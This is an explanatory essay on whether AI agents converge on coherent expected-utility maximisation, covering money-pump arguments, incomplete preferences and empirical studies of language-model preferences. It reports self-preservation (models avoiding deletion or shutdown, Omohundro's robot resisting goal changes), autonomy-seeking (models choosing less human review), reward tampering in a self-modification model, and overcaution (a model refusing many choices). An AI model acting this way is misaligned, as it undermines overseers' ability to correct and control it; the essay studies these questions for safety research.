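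A different trader can still exploit the agent. The agent starts with van A, and the trader first offers to go away for £1. If the agent refuses, the trader offers a free swap of A for B and leaves if the agent accepts. If the agent refuses again, the trader offers a free swap of A for C. The agent reasons backwards. It would swap A for C, so refusing B means ending up with C. It prefers B to C, so it would accept B if it refused to pay. It prefers A to B by more than £1, so it pays. It could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends the axioms of expected utility with arguments of this kind in his 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*.

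Cyclic preferences therefore expose an agent to losses. But removing the cycles does not make the agent an expected-utility maximiser, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires other axioms, including completeness.

### Incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that the "coherence theorems" writers on AI safety had cited for years do not exist. These theorems supposedly showed that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless some utility function represents its preferences. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

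Thornley examined the results usually cited to show that pressure to avoid losses makes agents rational. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not mention losses. Dutch book arguments show that an agent with inconsistent probabilities will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, but they constrain only the agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem identifies the policies that no other policy dominates, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness in his own 2007 derivation.

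An agent has incomplete preferences if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. Adding a small bonus to one option ends indifference but may leave a preferential gap in place. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh. But adding a dollar to a Fabergé egg may not help someone who cannot choose between the egg and a long-lost wedding album.

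Now let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− and has a gap between B and each of the others. It starts with A, and a trader offers to swap A for B, and then B for A−. In neither case does the agent prefer what it has to what it is offered, so it may accept both offers and end up with the egg alone, a dollar poorer.

It may do so, but its preferences don't compel it to, whereas those of the agent with the three vans did. Thornley proposes that such an agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, once the agent has given up A, it will not accept A−, so it keeps the album. Since it never ranked the album below A, it has lost nothing by its own standards.

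Thornley shows that the rule never forces the agent to take an option it likes less than another available option, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must choose between B and C. If B is worse than A, the rule requires C. That would go against the agent's preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw being left with two options worse than A would not have turned A down.

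The rule works only if the agent remembers what it has turned down. An agent that forgets it once had A has no reason to refuse A−. If the agent rewrites itself and its successor doesn't inherit that record, a trader can wait for the rewrite and then offer A−.

### Would it rewrite itself to fill the gaps?

John Wentworth, who writes on the theory of agents, once took a view close to Thornley's. His example was an agent that prefers anchovy pizza when it has anchovy and mushroom when it has mushroom. It never trades one for the other, so nobody can exploit it. He later changed his mind, and in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) he and Lorell argued that an agent with incomplete preferences can commit itself to more complete ones, or rewrite itself to have them, and do strictly better even by its original preferences.

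For example, suppose a robot delivers parcels to a hospital and a school. It ranks one result above another only if the first is at least as good for both places and better for at least one, and it judges uncertain results by their averages. Its usual round delivers 5 parcels to each. Every day a dispatcher tosses a coin to decide which of two alternative rounds to offer it. The hospital round delivers 9 parcels to the hospital and 4 to the school, and the school round delivers 4 to the hospital and 9 to the school.

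| Policy | Hospital, average | School, average |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both rounds | 5 | 5 |
| Accept only the hospital round | 7 | 4.5 |
| Accept only the school round | 4.5 | 7 |
| Accept both rounds | 6.5 | 6.5 |

A robot that refuses every change that makes either customer worse off will stick to its usual round forever. If it rewrote itself to maximise the total number of parcels, it would accept both alternatives, and on average both customers would get more. The original robot prefers that result too, so it has a reason to rewrite itself this way, which would make its preferences complete.

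Thornley replied in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that the argument covers only one way of deciding with incomplete preferences, which he calls a myopic veto rule. Under this rule, the agent turns down a trade if any of its utility functions ranks the offer below what it has. He agreed that an agent with this rule can end up with a dominated strategy. But the robot could compare the four policies in the table instead of judging each day's offer separately. It would then rule out refusing in both rounds without changing its preferences.

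Sami Petersen formalized this reply with a rule for choosing among whole plans. The rule guarantees that an agent with incomplete preferences could not have done better, given what it knew and valued. He made no assumptions about the size or complexity of the agent's decision trees.

Wentworth and Lorell also claimed that an agent whose strategy is not dominated is in effect maximising utility. The parcel example partly supports this. Accepting both rounds maximises the total number of parcels, and accepting only the hospital round is the best policy for a robot that values a hospital parcel more than four times as much as a school parcel. An observer can find weights that fit whichever of the three remaining policies the robot adopts. But the robot might act as if it had different weights in the next town, and its preferences would allow that. Thornley rejects the claim for agents in general.

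Thornley and Petersen have the better argument on the narrower question of whether the robot would rewrite itself. Once the robot compares whole policies, it has no preference among the three that remain, so it gains nothing further by completing its preferences. Nothing stops it from completing them, though, and it might do so to save computation. With 20 kinds of offer instead of two, it would have to compare over a million combinations of accepting and refusing, whereas a robot that maximises a total needs only one sum per offer.

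Thornley has a practical interest in this because he has suggested training agents to have incomplete preferences so that they neither resist nor seek shutdown. If such agents tended to complete their preferences when they rewrote themselves, the first rewrite could remove this safeguard.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in 2018. Even if an agent maximises expected utility, we can't infer anything about what it will do from that alone, because any behaviour maximises some utility function.

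The agent that paid £3 to get its own van back shows why. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) works through a similar case with an apple, a banana and a carrot. Suppose the agent cares about what it has at each moment, and values having B after the first trade, A after the second and C after the third at more than £1 each. Described this way, its preferences contain no cycle, and it paid less for each thing than it valued having it at that moment. An even simpler trick is to assign a positive utility to each action the agent takes and zero to every other, so that whatever it does has the highest possible utility.

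Bales accepts the point and concludes that predictions require some limit on which utility functions an AI might have. If the agent cares only about its final van and its final bank balance, paying £3 to end up with the van it started with is a mistake. But someone has to show that the agent cares only about these things, perhaps by studying how current training methods shape goals, or by arguing that simple utility functions are more likely than complicated ones. The predictions may then depend more on knowledge of the agent's goals than on the theorem.

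Shah put the objection to Krueger in the discussion of convergent rationality, calling von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem vacuous in this setting. He still expects people to build goal-directed systems, because that is the only way we know to get AI systems to do what we want. But some useful software, such as Google Maps, works without goals of its own. Krueger granted that the theorem can be vacuous but thought that in practice researchers can recognise goal-directed agents and infer their biases from their behaviour. He also agreed that people's incentives to build such agents are a larger source of risk than any tendency of AI systems to become rational by themselves.

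Shah's objection weakens an outside observer's predictions about an agent more than it weakens Omohundro's argument. An observer can always invent a utility function under which the £3 was well spent, but the agent uses the preferences it actually acts on to decide whether to rewrite itself. An agent that likes swapping vans has nothing to repair. But if the circuit of swaps leaves it worse off by its own values, it has a reason to rewrite itself, even if an observer can find a utility function that fits its behaviour.

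### Is it worth being impossible to exploit?

Bales examined the whole argument from exploitation to expected utility and, unlike Thornley, found the main gap at continuity, an axiom for which nobody has found a money pump. He suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to predict behaviour, though he doesn't defend this in detail.

The robot that accepts no risk to a pedestrian to save time, for example, violates continuity. It would pay a penny to avoid a risk of hitting someone, whether that risk was 10% or 0.0001%. Each penny buys a lower risk, which the robot values, so it never suffers a guaranteed loss, though some people find its choices foolish. An agent can therefore be immune to money pumps without maximising expected utility. Theorists can still model such an agent, either by assuming continuity as a simplification or by using more general mathematics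 that does without it, though the more general mathematics rules out less behaviour.

Bales also doubts that capable agents will bother to make themselves immune to money pumps. His evidence includes company boards, which decide by majority vote even under heavy competition. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Each director's preferences are consistent, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Omohundro had noticed the same pattern in systems with many components, where conflict between rational parts makes the whole irrational. Boards keep voting anyway, presumably because money pumps seldom affect them or because voting has advantages that outweigh the risk.

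Immunity to money pumps is less useful than it first appears. A money pump requires someone who knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and controls the goods involved. That person could often do just as well with lies, threats or a better knowledge of the stock market, and consistent preferences don't protect against any of those. Making preferences consistent also takes time that the agent could spend learning about the stock market, and checking preferences over detailed descriptions of the world takes a great deal of computation.

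Greater intelligence may even make consistency harder. Bales cites observations that many non-human animals come close to satisfying the axioms, while people violate them. One possible reason is that an agent that draws finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent. Bales acknowledges that none of this is decisive. Animals and company boards are also a loose guide to software that can inspect its own code. He thinks pressure to avoid exploitation will push advanced AI towards expected-utility maximisation, especially where exploitation is a real danger, though not necessarily very far.

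### When self-repair pays

We can use Omohundro's condition about expense to test his argument on the agent with the three vans. Suppose that finding the cycle, removing it and checking the new program costs £50, and each round of trades costs the agent £3. If the agent expects traders to take it round the cycle ten times in all, it stands to lose £30 and should leave its preferences alone. If it expects twenty rounds, it stands to lose £60, so the repair is worth paying for. Whether the agent should remove the flaw therefore depends on how many of these trades it expects, which may be more in a busy market than in a warehouse.

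The £50 leaves out a drawback that only the agent itself would recognise. To break the cycle, the agent must give up one of its preferences. Bales considers a successor that prefers A to C, where the original preferred C to A. When this successor has van C, it will pay £1 to swap it for van A, which the original agent considers worse. Whichever of the three preferences the agent gives up, it can expect its successor to make some trade of this kind. The agent may accept such trades to stop the pump, but the repair is no longer simply a gain by its own values.

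The agent's preferences also don't settle which repair to make. It prefers a successor that ends up with A to one that ends up with B, one with B to one with C, and one with C to one with A. There is no best choice, so the repaired agent's goals may depend on something as arbitrary as which repair the original agent considered first.

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, law professor Peter Salib disputes an earlier step in the argument, the assumption that any capable, goal-seeking system will naturally try to make itself more capable. He argues that such a system's incentives are more complicated. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends the assumption. It argues that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal, but that the changes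 an AI prefers to make to itself may not be the ones we would like.

An agent that edits itself therefore has a reason to remove an inconsistency if it can detect the inconsistency, counts the result as a loss, and expects to lose less by repairing it than by leaving it in place. Cyclic preferences can meet these conditions in a world full of traders. A preferential gap need not meet them, because the agent can avoid the loss by following a suitable rule for choosing, without repairing the gap. The agent also has no such reason to fix mistakes that it does not regard as mistakes. Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner, for example, has no reason to stop dumping dirt, because dumping dirt is not a loss by its own utility function.

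## How far are today's AI systems from the rationality their developers intend?

Theory can show which flaws an agent would have a reason to repair, but researchers have to test a real system to find out which flaws it has. Most recent tests concern language models, which are neural networks that developers first train to predict text and then train further by rewarding good answers.

The results depend on the standard used to judge the system. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi note that language models can look irrational without failing at their training goal, because researchers evaluate them against a different goal. For example, a model that predicts human writing well will reproduce common human mistakes, which then lower its score on a logic test. The relevant standard here is the utility function the developers intended.

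### Three parts of the gap

A company that wants its delivery robot to bring parcels to the right customers in good condition may write down the wrong objective. This happened with the vacuum cleaner, which was rewarded for collecting dirt and so dumped the dirt back on the floor.

Training may select the wrong policy even when the objective is right. It favours policies that score well on the examples the developers supply, whether or not those policies contain a utility function. If every customer in those examples lives in the last house on the street, a robot that always drives to the end of the street scores as well as one that reads the address. In a new town where customers live elsewhere on the street, the robot that ignores addresses will consistently deliver to the wrong house. A commenter on RobertM's *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* (2026) recalled a real case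 from a platform game, in which the developers wanted the agent to fetch a coin but it learned to run to the right.

Finally, the robot may not behave the same way twice. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from the company Anthropic, gave a different response nearly every time researchers asked it the same question about being disconnected.

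That example comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, who also put the three parts of the gap into a formula:

Error = Bias² + Variance, where Bias = Bias(spec) + Bias(mesa)

Bias(spec) is the distance between the written objective and the intended one. Bias(mesa) is the distance between the written objective and what the system does on average. Variance is how much the system's behavior varies around that average.

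A change of wording can add to either bias or variance. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models learned that people had chosen 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas, two unfamiliar currencies. The models then favoured a safe option when it paid in Tenits, though the people may simply have wanted the larger number. ChatGPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, inferred a liking for Tenits in every response the researchers reviewed. The effect was nearly as large as when people really did prefer one currency (0.72 standard deviations against 0.82). The error would appear as a consistent bias in a test that used only this prompt, but as scatter in a test that averaged over many prompts with different cues.

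Hägele and colleagues doubt that training easily produces a utility maximiser. A language model moves from one state to the next as it writes, and very few systems of that kind consistently optimise any fixed quantity. RobertM replied, quoting a Claude model, that very few such systems write grammatical English either, yet training produces ones that do. Sohl-Dickstein, one of Hägele's co-authors, agreed and said the point was that developers have to work hard for almost every property they want. The rarity of optimisers is therefore a reason not to presume that any well-trained system is one, but it doesn't show that training can't produce one.

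### Do a model's preferences fit a utility function?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether 23 language models of various sizes rank outcomes consistently. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked each model which of two it preferred. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders, then looked for a set of utilities that would reproduce the answers.

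Because a model's answers vary, each outcome *x* gets a bell curve of utilities, with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*), rather than a single number. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

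The larger the model, the better these utilities predicted its choices. Larger models also produced fewer cycles like the one with the three vans. For the largest models, cycles made up less than 1% of the triples sampled, compared with the quarter expected from a model that answered by coin flip. Larger models came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires. This held even when the model had to estimate the odds itself, as with the winner of a future election.

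Ranking outcomes in a questionnaire is easier than acting on the ranking. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, so the utilities leave many choices unexplained. The questionnaire can also hide a fault. A model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent between all outcomes, because each pair is presented in both orders and the answers would cancel out. This is probably a minor problem for the larger models, which gave more decisive answers across both orders.

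One of their findings suggests that larger models are in one respect less rational. The researchers offered models $1,000 now or another sum up to five years later. A constant discount factor, like the delivery robot's γ, fitted the answers of larger models worse than those of smaller ones, while a hyperbola fitted them better. Hyperbolic discounting makes an agent change its mind as time passes. Suppose a delay of *n* months divides the value of money by 1 + 0.1*n*:

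| Choice | Value of $1,000 | Value of $1,500 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 now or $1,500 in 6 months | $1,000 | $938 | $1,000 |
| $1,000 in 12 months or $1,500 in 18 months | $455 | $536 | $1,500 |

The agent in the second row plans to wait for the larger sum. A year later it faces the choice in the first row and takes the smaller one, though it has learned nothing new. People tend to discount this way too. Mazeika and colleagues read the result as a sign that larger models give considerable weight to the distant future, but it is also evidence against their preferences becoming more coherent in every respect.

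A good fit also does not mean that a model has the utilities its developers intended. The utilities fitted to GPT-4o implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although a model may deny any such preference when asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues also described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and found that larger models were more averse to reversals of their strong preferences. They stress that this does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

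### Trade-offs that affect the model itself

A model risks nothing by saying that it would like a parrot, but in *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) looked for preferences about outcomes that would affect the model. They told models to maximise their points in a game where a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and scores that many points. Each of five versions has a different penalty for picking 3, with a severity from 0 to 10: deletion, shutdown, restricted capabilities, less computing power or more human oversight. A sixth version has no penalty, but picking 2 earns the model free time.

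If a model gives some weight to both earning points and avoiding deletion, it should pick 3 when the severity is 0 and may stop picking it as the severity rises. Mikaelson and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, running each severity level 50 times. Of the 48 combinations of model and stimulus, they classed only 5 as coherent trade-offs, while 17 showed a weak trade-off and 26 showed none.

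Some of the coherent cases had a clear cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the points until the deletion rank reached 5 and then stopped. Claude Opus 4.1 avoided any deletion rank above 0 but showed no trade-off for any other stimulus. However, models did not steadily improve from one generation to the next. GPT-4o showed at least a weak trade-off in all six categories, while the newer GPT-5 did so in three.

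The figure of 5 in 48 makes the models look more disorderly than they were. A model that always picks 3, whatever the penalty, follows its instructions and has consistent preferences that give the penalty no weight. The study's classification cannot distinguish this from having no preferences. Its test for a coherent trade-off is also strict, because the share of runs in which the model picks a given option must never move in the wrong direction as the severity rises. With 50 runs per level, chance alone can break such a pattern. GPT-4o's choices shifted by 90 percentage points across the levels of capability restriction, but the study still called this trade-off weak because the shift was neither smooth nor a single clean switch.

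Mikaelson and colleagues also tested whether the models avoided deletion only because it would stop them earning points in later rounds. They told the models that this was the final round, which should have removed that motive. The results didn't fit a purely strategic explanation, though this test used only 10 runs per level. The study is stronger evidence that models differ in how they respond to threats than that most models lack coherent preferences.

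### Attitudes to risk in the models of 2026

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent systems. In its basic experiment, a model chooses between a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure payment of between 5 and 15 tokens. The sure payment at which the model switches is its certainty equivalent. A risk-neutral model, which chooses by average payoff alone, values the gamble at 10 tokens, but its measured switch point is about 9.5 because the sure payments rise in whole tokens.

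The certainty equivalent for OpenAI's full-size models has moved steadily towards that number, from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The newer models' answers also varied less when a question was repeated or its format changed, and within each generation the larger models generally varied less than the smaller ones.

Four frontier models from 2026 then took a harder test, which used 37 rewordings that kept the prompt's content and 31 variants that added a sentence that should not affect a real preference. The table shows the spread of each model's certainty equivalent, in tokens. The rewording column covers the 37 rewordings, excluding the most variable fifth of the results.

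| Model | Same prompt repeated | Rewording | Order of options | Offers shown together or separately | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.022 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.860 | 0.950 | 1.459 | 0.431 |

Changes that should not matter have almost no effect on three of the four models. For Opus 5, showing the offers one at a time rather than together moved the switching point by about 1.5 tokens on a gamble worth ten. The paper describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but these figures measure spread, and a larger spread means less stability, so Opus 5 is the least stable.

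Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the newer models are steadier because they calculate a gamble's average payoff. A model that computes 0.5 × 20 = 10 gets the same answer however the question is worded. Older models came closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the offers at once or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier. Models can also be steady without maximising the average. In some scenarios, the low outcome was a definite disaster, such as the closure of a bridge, and models avoided the gamble whatever the wording, even when its average was higher. Their answers shifted far more when the low outcome was just a smaller amount of something and the prompt left it open whether caution was appropriate. Models seem to be stable when one rule clearly determines the answer.

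Larger stakes made the frontier models more cautious. The researchers offered gambles that paid either half or one and a half times an average amount, and raised that amount from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10, but at $10 million it gave up about 8% of the average in exchange for a guaranteed payment. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up 10% at $10 and 24% at $10 million. Two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk-neutral at every amount.

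This pattern, which the study calls inconsistency, need not violate the axioms of expected utility. Someone with $1 million whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth would be almost perfectly risk-neutral about the $10 gamble, but would give up about 12% of the average payoff to avoid the $10 million one. A single utility function explains both choices. But the finding does mean that we can't predict how a model will handle large sums from how it handles small ones.

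Some models also value a gamble differently depending on who gets the tokens. Opus 5 valued the gamble at 7.98 tokens when choosing for a human, 9.10 for itself and 9.48 for another AI. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 9.50 in all three cases. Five of the nine models in this part of the study distinguished between recipients, and those five were at least as cautious for a human as for themselves or another AI.

All the gambles had even odds, so the study does not cover small chances of disaster. Nobody received anything from the gambles, and Mikaelson and colleagues also warn that choices between lotteries may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own for hours.

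### Consistent errors and random errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* found the most disorder in long tasks. Hägele and colleagues asked whether a failing AI system will steadily pursue the wrong goal or behave erratically. To measure this, they divided variance by total error, a ratio they now call error-incoherence.

Suppose a delivery takes 10 minutes, and four systems each estimate the time on four separate runs:

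| System | Estimates | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13, 13, 13, 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| B | 7, 13, 7, 13 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| C | 12, 14, 12, 14 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| D | 9, 11, 9, 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

System C's estimates average 13, which is 3 too high, so its squared bias is 9. Each estimate is 1 away from that average, so its variance is 1. A and B have the same total error but fail in opposite ways. If developers improved C until it matched D, its answers would scatter as much as before and its total error would fall from 10 to 1, but its error-incoherence would rise from 10% to 100%. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can be high even when very little error remains.

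Multiple-choice answers have no numerical average, so the researchers used the probabilities a model gives to each option. The error on a run is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the right option. If there are two options and *p* is 0.8 on one run and 0.2 on the next, the average error is 0.916. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities gives a typical answer of 50% for each option, and the error of that answer, 0.693, is the bias term. The remaining 0.223 is variance, so the error-incoherence is 24%.

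The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about attitudes to AI safety. The researchers generally collected at least 30 answers per question.

Longer reasoning went with a larger random share of error in every task and model the researchers measured. Harder questions usually take longer, which could explain the pattern, so they also compared answers to the same question. The random share was clearly larger when the reasoning was longer than usual, although the longer and shorter answers were about equally accurate. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers an explanation unrelated to the models. For many questions, a short plausible argument can reach only one or two of the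 options, whereas a long one can reach almost any of them. The correlation would still hold, but it might reflect the questions more than how models reason.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. The random share of their errors fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, a trend that Hägele and colleagues call noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at moving towards it steadily.

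RobertM objected that the paper's abstract emphasised the results that supported its argument, since coherence improved or did not change in most of the experiments on model size. For example, among Google's Gemma 3 models, the random share of errors fell as size increased on four of five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this depends on how the experiments are weighted, because two of the three main settings show incoherence rising with intelligence. But one of those settings is the experiment with small networks, and the other is a survey in which people ranked animals, companies and AI models by how clever and how coherent they seemed, so RobertM's description is fairer for language models alone.

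RobertM objected to the word "coherence", pointing out that a broken program that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent by this measure, and that a dangerous system could have tiny errors that are nearly all random. The researchers conceded that the term had caused confusion and that parts of their blog post had overstated what the results imply for superintelligent systems, and they revised the post. Sohl-Dickstein still thinks random errors are the better kind, because a system that drifts into an unintended goal on one run is unlikely to pursue the same goal on the next. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

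Averaging several answers can reduce scatter. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and combined them in groups of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, doubling the group size halved the variance and left the bias unchanged. Averaging helps little, however, once an agent has taken an action that it cannot undo.

### Has rising capability brought rising coherence?

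More capable models are mostly more coherent on short, clearly stated choices. Mazeika and colleagues found fewer preference cycles in larger models, and newer OpenAI models gave steadier answers than older ones on the risk benchmark. Neither study shows that systems become coherent in every respect as they become more capable. Opus 5 is far more sensitive to wording than its rivals, larger models discount the future less consistently, and GPT-5 made fewer trade-offs than GPT-4o. The benchmark's researchers conclude from Opus 5's results that scale does not automatically produce risk neutrality. Developers' training choices probably matter as much as scale, whatever effect pressure to avoid losses may have in the long run.

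The risk benchmark found steady answers, while *The Hot Mess of AI* found growing disorder. Both findings can be right, because variation builds up over a long task unless something corrects it. A system with a 99% chance of staying on course at each step has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without straying. If developers raise the figure for each step to 99.9%, the chance of completing all 100 rises to about 90%. But if they then give the system tasks of 1,000 steps, the chance falls back to about 37%, so the system still strays on most tasks even though each step is much more reliable.

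A steady AI system may also keep the wrong objective. In one of the benchmark's scenarios, an AI system chooses how many of its decisions it may make without human review. A strict framework allows a fixed number in every hundred, and a looser one gives an even chance of 80 or 10, which averages 45. Mikaelson and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash compared the averages and chose the looser framework over a guaranteed 34. Opus 5 chose the strict framework even when it guaranteed only 14, and explained that its own autonomy was not something to maximise. Such explanations may not reflect how a model decides. Caution can also go too far, as when the later Opus 5.5 refused to make a large share of the choices.

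GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash are the more rational systems when judged by stability. But the prompt never told them that more autonomy was better, and their developers may well not have wanted them to assume it. Hägele and colleagues worry that mistakes in the written objective will make up most of the gap as more capable systems close its other two parts.

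## Does a fully rational agent stay rational when it can rewrite itself?

Whether a fully rational agent stays rational when it can rewrite itself depends on how it values its future, because "maximise expected utility" has more than one meaning once the utility function can change. The question matters even if nobody ever builds such an agent, because if a perfect optimiser would wreck its own goals, there would be little reason to expect better of a weaker system.

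### Why an agent might protect its goals

In the 2008 paper that described the drive towards self-improvement, Omohundro also argued that almost all advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on his website Self-Aware Systems, gives the example of a robot that values only chess. If someone tries to change its utility function so that it also values checkers, the robot resists, because the change would lead it to play less chess, which is a loss by its current utility function.

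This argument works even if the robot has no special attachment to its goals. The robot judges a change to its goals like any other action, by the results it expects, and a successor with different goals will usually produce fewer of the results the robot wants. Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as a system so poor that it accepts a marketer's money to change its goals, but these mostly depend on how others respond to the change.

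The argument assumes that the agent foresees how the new program will act, and that it judges those actions by its old utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows what happens when one of these assumptions fails.

### A model of self-modification

In the usual model of an agent, including Hutter's AIXI, actions affect only the environment. Everitt and colleagues split each action into two parts:

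*a*ₜ = (*ǎ*ₜ, πₜ₊₁)

The first part, *ǎ*ₜ, affects the world, like a move in chess. The second part, πₜ₊₁, is the policy the agent will use next. After the environment responds with a percept, πₜ₊₁ chooses both the next move and the policy after that. An agent that doesn't modify itself chooses its current policy every time.

In another version of the model, the second part of the action is a utility function, *u*ₜ₊₁, and the successor follows the best policy for that function. The agent can still bring about any change of policy, because every policy is optimal for some utility function, as in Shah's objection.

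The model lets the agent make any change to itself at any step, which exaggerates what real agents can do. Everitt and colleagues chose this deliberately, because an agent that refuses harmful rewrites when every rewrite is available should also refuse them when only a few are. Self-modification does not have to involve editing code. Their examples include a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its software, and a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock.

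Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in this model. Suppose the delivery robot takes the short route every day until it falls into the trench, and takes the long route from then on. Its behaviour changes, but its policy stays the same, because a policy gives an action for every possible history. The robot's policy is to take the short route if the history contains no fall, and the long route otherwise. The same is true of Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps updating its estimates of how good each action is. This may also change the weights of a neural network that stores the estimates, but a fixed procedure computes each new estimate from the history. The agent modifies itself only if it replaces that procedure.

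### Three agents and a chess program

All the agents in the paper maximise a discounted sum of utilities, with each step's utility between 0 and 1. They differ in which utility function they use to score the future and which policy they expect to follow then.

| Agent | Scores a future step by | Expects future actions to come from |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have by then | Its current policy or its future one |
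| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current policy |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | The policy it will have by then |

The hedonistic agent has two possible entries in the last column because its problem arises either way.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. After each move it receives a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either player has just won. The designers set its utility equal to this reward and expect it to look for good moves. But because of a bug in the interface, the agent can type a certain command that changes its utility function to one that always returns 1.

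Some made-up numbers show how each agent would value that command. Let γ be 0.9, so a utility of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Honest play earns an average of 0.6 per step, so it is worth 6. Suppose the agent can add the command to an ordinary move without losing a turn. Its successor will then get full utility whatever it types, so it will often type nonsense and earn an average reward of only 0.1 per step.

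| Agent | Value of honest play | Value of setting utility to 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrite |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Honest play |

The hedonistic agent scores the future with the function that always returns 1, so it rates the rewrite as perfect. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing good chess after the rewrite, so it sees no difference. The realistic agent expects 0.6 for the present move and 0.1 for each move after that. The later moves add 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.9, so the total is 1.5.

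### The three theorems

Theorem 14 in the paper generalises the first row. No policy has a higher hedonistic value than the one that sets utility to 1 at every step. No step can score more than 1, so no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), which is exactly the value of the rewriting policy.

After the rewrite, the agent has no reason to play well. In the worst case, according to Everitt and colleagues, it cares only about surviving to keep collecting its perfect score, and people may find it hard to stop. It might instead not care whether anyone shuts it down. The researchers did not work out the exact conditions for each outcome.

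By Theorem 15, two policies have the same ignorant value if they differ only in the successor they choose at one step. Both take the same action in the world, so the ignorant agent expects the same percepts. The utility function does not depend on rewrites, and the agent expects its old policy to choose its later actions in both cases. The two sums are therefore equal term by term.

An ignorant agent does not want to change itself, but it has no reason to avoid it either. It might take an action that damages its own circuits because it rates that action equal to a harmless one. Designers can easily build such an agent by accident if they make the usual assumption that an agent's actions never affect the agent itself.

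Theorem 16 states that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally, as judged by the first utility function. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor policy that would make a bad move after one particular reply by its opponent. The agent gives every possible reply a nonzero probability, so the bad move lowers the expected value of choosing that successor. Keeping the first policy avoids this loss. A policy that chose the successor would therefore not be optimal, which contradicts the assumption that the first policy is optimal. The same argument applies at every later step.

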